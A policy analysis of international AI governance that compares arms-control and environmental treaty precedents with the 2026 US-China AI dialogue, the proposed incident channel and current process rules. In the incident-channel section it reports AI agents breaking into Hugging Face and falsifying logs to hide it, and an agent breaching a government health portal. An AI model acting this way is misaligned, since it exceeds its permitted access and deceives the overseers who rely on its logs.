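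The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2023, members of the chemical convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international supervision. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years while party to the biological convention, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted.

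From 1995, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification protocol. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the 2001 compromise text would have required states to declare the facilities they could most easily divert to weapons work, accept visits to randomly chosen sites and allow investigations of suspected cheating. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks broke down that July when the United States rejected the text. The United States later proposed annual meetings instead and, according to the Arms Control Association, was the only party that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate.

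The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in a speech published as *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). He argued that chemical inspection works because the chemicals needed to make weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so finding an undeclared plant of this kind is itself grounds for suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory, he said, could work on weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. His government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information, but would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk.

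Mahley had an interest in this conclusion, since by his own account the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and so the most to lose from visitors. Still, the United States didn't object to inspection as such, since it had ratified the chemical treaty, which includes inspections, only four years earlier, though under a different president. Its objection was that inspectors might learn its other secrets, the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, and still not find out whether it was complying.

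The Biological Weapons Convention remains weak even though the dispute has ended. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) considers how to reinforce it against threats that now include AI-enabled ones.

### Process rules and certificates

After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to review each other's nuclear safety rather than give an international body power over it. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, each party reports on its own plants every three years and answers questions from the others. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Nearly every country with nuclear power joined, since each kept control of its own plants. The convention has made regulators explain themselves to one another, but it is hard to say how many accidents it has prevented.

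The rule was also difficult to strengthen. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required owners to bring older plants closer to modern standards. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. Governments that accept a process rule may still reject a design standard, even after a second disaster.

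Rival states have also accepted process rules with each other. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence publication, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such confidence-building measures were easy to accept because they did not limit either side's arsenal, but states can also abandon them easily. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

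Oil tanker rules are the closest precedent in this record for an evaluation requirement. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and then pump it out at sea, along with the leftover oil. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but nobody monitored ships in mid-ocean, and they discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for the seawater. Inspectors in port could see whether a ship had them, and ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, although the new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. An AI licence that depended on a test would work in a similar way, provided that testers could observe what mattered as easily as an inspector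 can see a tank.

### What does high compliance prove?

The tanker figures come from an argument about compliance. High compliance with treaties may show only that states promise what they would have done anyway, since they choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. Many scholars took it as good news that states usually keep their treaties and seldom face punishment when they don't. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds that its orchestras make as few mistakes as those in a neighbouring district and concludes that rehearsals waste money, but she overlooks that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

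Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so require heavier punishment. In their example, two countries each have tariffs of 100 percent and want to lower them together. If one cheats, the other can suspend the deal. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to suspend it forever can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

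American and Soviet arms control before 1987 fits this argument well. The first agreement on strategic missiles, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly existing levels and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. SALT II never entered into force, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense, both sides complied with it until 1986. Their compliance seems less impressive if the treaty mostly allowed what they had already planned.

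The later treaties are harder to explain this way. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that these cuts look deep, but point out that the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. Nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have wanted if it had survived, so the two treaties don't show whether states will accept deep cuts without the threat of punishment.

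Downs and colleagues use the name "managerial school" for the scholars they criticise, who treat a breach as a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their agreements. Officials follow established rules because rethinking every decision takes time and effort. They also feel bound by law, and their country wouldn't have signed a treaty that didn't reflect its interests. States often fall short without having decided to cheat. The text may be vague, the government may lack the means to comply, or circumstances may have changed. The remedies are clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

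"On Compliance" admits that nobody can prove that states tend to comply with treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. The paper also warns against confusing compliance with success. Members of the whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

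Their best answer to the orchestra story is that negotiation can change what states want. Ministries argue over their position for years and sometimes discover interests they hadn't recognised, so a loose agreement may lead to a serious one. The ozone treaties developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding limits, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. Its members later tightened it into a much deeper, near-total phase-out, though Downs and colleagues dismiss the 1987 agreement as shallow because most of the reductions came before ratification. A similar path for AI would need time, and Finke points out that AI development is fast and exponential, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear.

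Each account seems right about a different kind of obligation. If a government fails to collect incident reports from its AI developers, the cause may well be a vague law or too few staff, and help would do more good than sanctions. Secretly training a model above an agreed cap, however, is probably a deliberate violation. The compliance record of easier treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with caps.

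### What successful caps had in common

States have nonetheless accepted some real caps, with mixed results.

| Cap and parties | What it limited | How states checked | What made it acceptable | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922: five naval powers | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size of ships | Declarations and naval intelligence | Savings for all; ratios close to existing fleets | Halted a battleship race; members cheated on ship sizes; lapsed in 1936 |
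| SALT I, 1972: United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers | Satellites | It froze much of what each side had | Launcher limits held while warheads multiplied |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987: same two | All ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Inspectors and factory monitoring | Equal end point; restricted inspections | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States left in 2019, citing Russian cheating |
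| START, 1991: same two | Strategic warheads and their launchers | Satellites, data exchange, inspectors | Equal limits; end of the Cold War | Deep cuts; the last successor treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: 24 countries at first, later 198 parties | Production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports; atmospheric measurements | Substitutes, aid, trade rules | Near-total phase-out |

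A rival can count warships, missile launchers and chemical factories, but counting has still left room for fraud. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it only after the naval treaty had lapsed. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew of.

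In AI, chips and data centres can be counted, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy, and ability can't be counted. *War on the Rocks* cites the difficulty of detecting cheating as one reason to doubt that arms control will work for AI. Limiting a proxy also shifts competition to whatever isn't limited. When SALT I limited launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile, and when the Washington treaty limited battleships, navies built cruisers. Finke expects the same of a compute cap, since developers would keep improving their algorithms and training data. Test-ban negotiators couldn't tell a weapon test from a "peaceful" explosion meant to dig a canal, so they treated every explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapon test. That approach is worth copying, since a general compute cap would likewise avoid having to distinguish civilian from military AI.

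The caps also depended on only a few parties at first. Five countries had the major navies, two had the major missile forces, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep agreements may need small memberships, because a small group can leave out the states most likely to defect and hold the rest to a higher standard. Of all the conditions for a cap, this is the one AI currently meets best, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. AI will meet it less well if chips spread and training a dangerous model becomes cheaper.

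Rough parity between states made a limit look fair, and without it some states had to make concessions to others. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. To win Japan over, the other two promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio anyway, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and members later added a fund to pay for their transition. The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them.

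Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a small gap by the standards of most technologies. Whether it is small enough depends on how much a seven-month lead is worth, and the two governments may disagree about that. Compensation is possible in principle, but it is hard to know what a state would accept in return for giving up a technology it expects to transform its economy and army.

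Most of these caps restricted something that states could do without. Companies could sell replacements for CFCs, militaries with nuclear weapons had limited use for nerve gas, and the largest nuclear tests no longer seemed necessary. AI seems less likely to meet this condition than any of the others. A state might make do with specialised models for medicine or engineering, but the ability that makes a general model dangerous is often what makes it valuable, and there is no substitute for that ability.

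States don't always insist on knowing exactly what they are giving up. The Washington treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences both restricted weapons that nobody had yet built, which could have left the parties militarily weaker. But the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, after deciding it wanted the defences.

### The treaties nobody signed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the treaties that scholars draw on when they propose limits on military AI, including START, the intermediate-range missile treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. States signed all of these, but other efforts failed, including the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy, the interwar attempts to limit air forces, the 1958 test-ban talks and the proposed verification protocol to the biological weapons convention. In most of these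 failures, the activity was hard to separate from ordinary industry or research, or one side refused the inspections the other demanded.

Studying only signed treaties leads to an overestimate of how often states accept caps. The successful caps covered countable objects and involved few parties, but many failed attempts may have shared these features, in which case the features would explain less of the success than they seem to. Some failures left no record because officials saw no prospect of agreement and never proposed one.

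Past failures don't show that a deal is impossible. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's resistance to on-site inspections helped to rule out a complete test ban. In 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev, American technicians measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site.

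## What have the United States, China and other governments said they will accept?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI risks and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither has agreed to limit what its companies build. Many other governments want more international rules than the United States does, but few have a frontier developer to apply those rules to.

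### The September summit

The talks grew out of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials held the first round under Trump around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The Biden administration had held one round with China in Geneva in 2024.

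After the September summit, the United States and China each published an account of what they had agreed about AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two steps in almost the same words, but called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Because the accounts match so closely, both governments very probably did accept the dialogue and the channel.

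The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and kept writing "AI". The disagreement changes little for now, because Trump uses the new term for AI in general. He prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The wording could matter in a binding agreement. If "superintelligence" were read as researchers use it, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far.

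A bigger gap is that neither government has defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. The answer affects how willing each state would be to use the channel. A government has good reason to warn its rival that an AI agent has escaped, since silence could look like an attack, but much less reason to admit that someone has stolen its best model.

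### What the incident channel could do

Recent accidents show why the two governments want a channel. VOA reports that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the United States had attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

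A hotline would let Washington explain quickly, but Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Technical evidence such as the agents' logs would be more convincing, but the logs could reveal how an American company works. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

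Triolo also says that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn the other about an incident that its companies have concealed. So the channel gives both countries a reason to adopt a process rule at home, although the channel itself restricts no one. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of an incident. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in in which an agent stole some data but damaged nothing might meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

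The channel is a confidence-building measure, like the Cold War hotline, whereas arms control would require at least one side to give up something it could otherwise have. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says dialogue could help build confidence and that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

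Confidence-building could still lead to stricter commitments, but the history is ambiguous. The American–Soviet hotline came weeks before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the fear caused by that crisis may explain the treaty better than the hotline does.

### An offer to compare testing methods

On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went somewhat further, saying he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

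This is the closest the two governments have come to the subject of evaluation requirements, but Bessent's plan wouldn't require any developer to test a model, show anyone the result or delay a release. He also said that he expected the exchange to happen, while both sides had already agreed to the incident channel.

Exchanging testing methods could still be useful. If Chinese developers learned a better way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, Americans would be safer too. The exchange also carries some risk, because a good test draws out a model's full ability, and methods for doing that may help a rival improve its models. The two governments could reduce this risk by discussing how to run and document tests while keeping the most sensitive test questions secret.

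### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Several news reports said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that comes from Trump. He told NBC that day, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) includes both remarks, but its headline makes the agreement sound much firmer.

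The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China's published account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", but it does not mention guardrails. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, later reported Trump's remarks about joint safeguards without confirming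 that Xi had agreed.

There is no public evidence that the two presidents chose any limits, though they may well have agreed in conversation that some would be good. "Guardrails" could mean a process rule, an evaluation requirement, a capability cap or none of these.

Bessent reported another understanding from Shenzhen on military AI. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would apply even to a ship's defensive gun, which may have only seconds to fire at an incoming missile. The second might exempt that gun and cover only large operations.

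VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xinhua didn't connect the remark with weapons.

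An earlier understanding is better documented. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The understanding Bessent described would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but so far only one side has reported it. The two governments could publish a shared text when they wanted to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, they and Russia released a joint declaration, quoted in Global Times, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

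Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why the United States resists limits

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. This could be compatible with his promise of joint guardrails, because two presidents could agree on guardrails without giving any international body power over American companies. But it suggests that his guardrails would be weak, since any effective limit would control AI in some way.

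His main reason is the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September he said the United States was ahead of China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". It also quotes him on why he didn't want to share technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His estimate is well above the seven months Finke gives. A government that overestimates its lead may believe it can safely talk, but it will also think it has more to lose from a cap.

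Trump also expects large benefits from AI. He called it the biggest technological transformation since the industrial revolution, according to Interfax-Ukraine, and "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader who thinks this way would weigh the harm of catastrophe lightly relative to the benefit of victory, which makes racing more attractive.

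Bessent gave another reason in September, when he told a congressional committee that large AI companies must not gain control of their own regulation because that would stop innovation. At the same hearing, described in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models by training their own models on the outputs, and said it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries.

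Chip controls make a mutual cap less appealing to Washington, because the United States can use them to slow China without slowing itself. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A cap would have to provide the United States with something that these controls don't, such as protection from accidents in its own laboratories.

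The administration still has reasons to talk to China. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Domestic pressure may also have played a part. KJZZ reports that Trump announced the guardrails after midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and amid growing technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

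### Why China wants talks but no slowdown

China's official position sounds more favourable to international rules. Guo said in May that the two leading AI powers should work together to promote AI development and improve its governance. But Beijing has also rejected a slowdown. It insists on human control, but that doesn't require a slowdown, because a company can promise to keep people in charge of a model of any size.

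China's second place in the AI race probably explains much of this. If both countries paused now, China would remain second, and if American chip controls stayed in place during the pause, it would also find it harder to catch up afterwards. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Some Chinese commentators also distrust the talks themselves. According to Asia Times (2026), they believe the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway. They expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

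China still has good reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump is its best option for doing that. A dialogue on AI helps preserve the relationship and requires China to give up very little. China's participation, like Trump's, is therefore weak evidence of how much it fears an AI catastrophe.

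China also gains influence by supplying AI to other countries. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. A cap on the strongest open models would weaken that offer, while a duty to publish a safety framework would barely affect it.

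### What other governments want

The United States is trying to limit joint action by other governments as well as its own commitments. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 can't compel its members to act, but Stan argues that national governments cite its language when they act at home. If the American position prevailed at the G20 meeting in Miami, advocates of an international regulator would find it harder to claim broad support.

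More than 30 political leaders have called for an international agency for AI. This would be delegation in Abbott and colleagues' terms, because governments would give some authority to a third party. The agency could collect incident reports, organise tests or enforce a cap. Collecting reports would require far less power than enforcing a cap. The call doesn't bind the leaders' governments, but it shows that delegation has political support outside Washington. However, an agency without the United States and China would have no authority over most frontier developers.

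The European Union has gone furthest in turning its concerns into law. Its AI Act treats the most capable models as a possible source of systemic risk and puts duties on companies that offer them in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. European governments therefore gain information about models they didn't build, while foreign companies bear most of the cost. European governments also have a commercial interest in other countries adopting similar rules, because European companies would then be at less of a disadvantage.

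Britain has put more emphasis on national security and testing. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test advanced models. But in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Britain would gain a good deal from an evaluation requirement, because its testers have expertise that other governments lack and each test gives them an early look at a foreign company's model.

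Most other middle powers have neither a market as large as Europe's nor Britain's experience of testing, but they could still suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone else's model made possible. An agency would give them a say in decisions that the two leading powers now make alone, and shared test results would save them the cost of running the tests themselves. A cap would stop few, if any, of their current projects. It would appeal less to a country that hopes to build a frontier model later, since it might prohibit that model.

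Many developing countries worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. In 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping poorer states develop AI skills and infrastructure, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. These governments have little to lose from a process rule that applies only to companies abroad. An expensive testing requirement could hurt them if it delayed cheap models or discouraged companies from releasing them openly. They would probably want something in return for supporting a capability cap, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which gave them money and extra time to comply. Access to chips or approved models would be an obvious offer.

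### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, for more than a decade. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In November 2026, members extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding limits.

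Most governments appear to want more than this. In 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution that called for progress towards an agreement, but the United States and Russia voted against it. China has supported a ban in principle but defines the forbidden weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, cannot be stopped once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would barely restrict them.

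Military advantage makes a broader ban harder to accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that under wartime pressure commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear rules about which decisions humans must make. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance with such rules, because a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspection.

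The outcome of these talks is only limited evidence about frontier models, but it does show that large majorities can't force the major military powers into a binding agreement, and that governments can spend years disagreeing over definitions. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would face both problems if they sought consensus among all countries.

But the weapons talks concern how armies use machines, many of which need only small, specialised models. Dozens of countries can build such weapons, whereas a treaty on frontier models could begin with two. An autonomous weapon also mainly threatens the enemy, so its owner has little selfish reason to give it up, but a frontier model that escapes control could harm the country that built it as well. So neither the deadlock over weapons nor Bessent's report of an understanding on military decisions shows whether the United States and China would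 accept a limit on frontier models.

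## Which process rules have states adopted, and how is compliance checked?

Most frontier AI commitments that governments have adopted so far are process rules, and few are binding. The only binding treaty has not entered into force. The other international instruments are voluntary, and most are addressed to companies rather than states. The firmest American rules are laws passed by individual US states, while the federal government has relied on promises.

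| Instrument | Who is covered | Main duty | Legal force | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Binding once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | Publication |
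| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Companies that volunteer | Answer a questionnaire on managing risks | None | Publication |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Cooperate on broad aims | None | None |
| California's SB 53, in force 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a framework, report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | State officials, whistleblowers |
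| New York's RAISE Act, in force 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | A new state office |
| Illinois's audit law | Large frontier developers | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | Statute | Independent auditors |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, a board committee | None | An outside auditor |

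### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, twenty countries and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's own members, which don't include the EU.

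The convention applies in full to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this choice a "get-out clause for the private sector". Norway chose to apply the obligations directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act.

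The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence altogether. More importantly for frontier AI, it doesn't apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It would therefore seldom cover the training of a frontier model, the stage a capability cap would restrict. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says the convention's flexible principles make it robust, but expects the exemptions for security and for most private companies to limit its effect.

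Once the convention is in force, parties will report to a conference that can interpret the text and discuss how well they are applying it. The convention has no court and no sanctions. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh classifies the convention as "expressive hard law". It is a treaty in form, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for rights-based regulation, which is good for their reputation. Signing does have some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies.

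The delay has ordinary causes, such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews. But Portfolio adds that ratification would start the conference's work, which could gradually build shared expectations of what the vague text requires. A government that likes the vagueness therefore has some reason to wait. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but the Trump administration has not sought ratification, so the signature is weak evidence of what the US would accept now.

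### From a request to a law

The duty to publish a safety framework began as a request. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explained that Britain had encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit the following February, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. California turned part of that promise into law in September 2025.

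Some of the Seoul signatories missed the deadline, but about a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features it lists include conditions for halting deployment, and for halting development, if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also include a process for updating the policy, so a company can rewrite its conditions later.

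California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It doesn't have to include a stopping point, and a company that leaves one out breaks no law by carrying on. Lawmakers left out a compulsory halt, the part closest to a capability cap, before the rule became binding.

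*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way to deal with uncertainty. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, and in return requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and legislators can use in later laws. According to the report, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

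These laws show what American legislators will impose on American companies, including most of the world's frontier developers, but not what the United States would accept in a treaty. California can't make commitments to China, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, that the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards.

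The main process rule is the accord that Trump and six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. California's SB 53 doesn't require an external auditor, but nobody can sue a company for failing to hire one under the accord.

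Congress may go further. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks large enough majorities in both parties may support whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress. He expects a strong standalone bill to be much harder to pass, because Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives.

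### International forums

The other international instruments produce information but impose almost no duties. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, named after the Hiroshima summit. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary questionnaire for companies to show how they were applying the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare them, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

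The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all countries can discuss it. Neither can instruct governments or companies. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's forty members when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026. The panel would have placed almost no burden on the United States, so the vote looks like an objection to UN involvement itself.

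At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Britain suggested global principles, according to [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. None of these proposals is a rule yet, and earlier talks suggest why agreement is slow. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep them from getting the technology. She now sees more agreement that governments should discuss AI safety.

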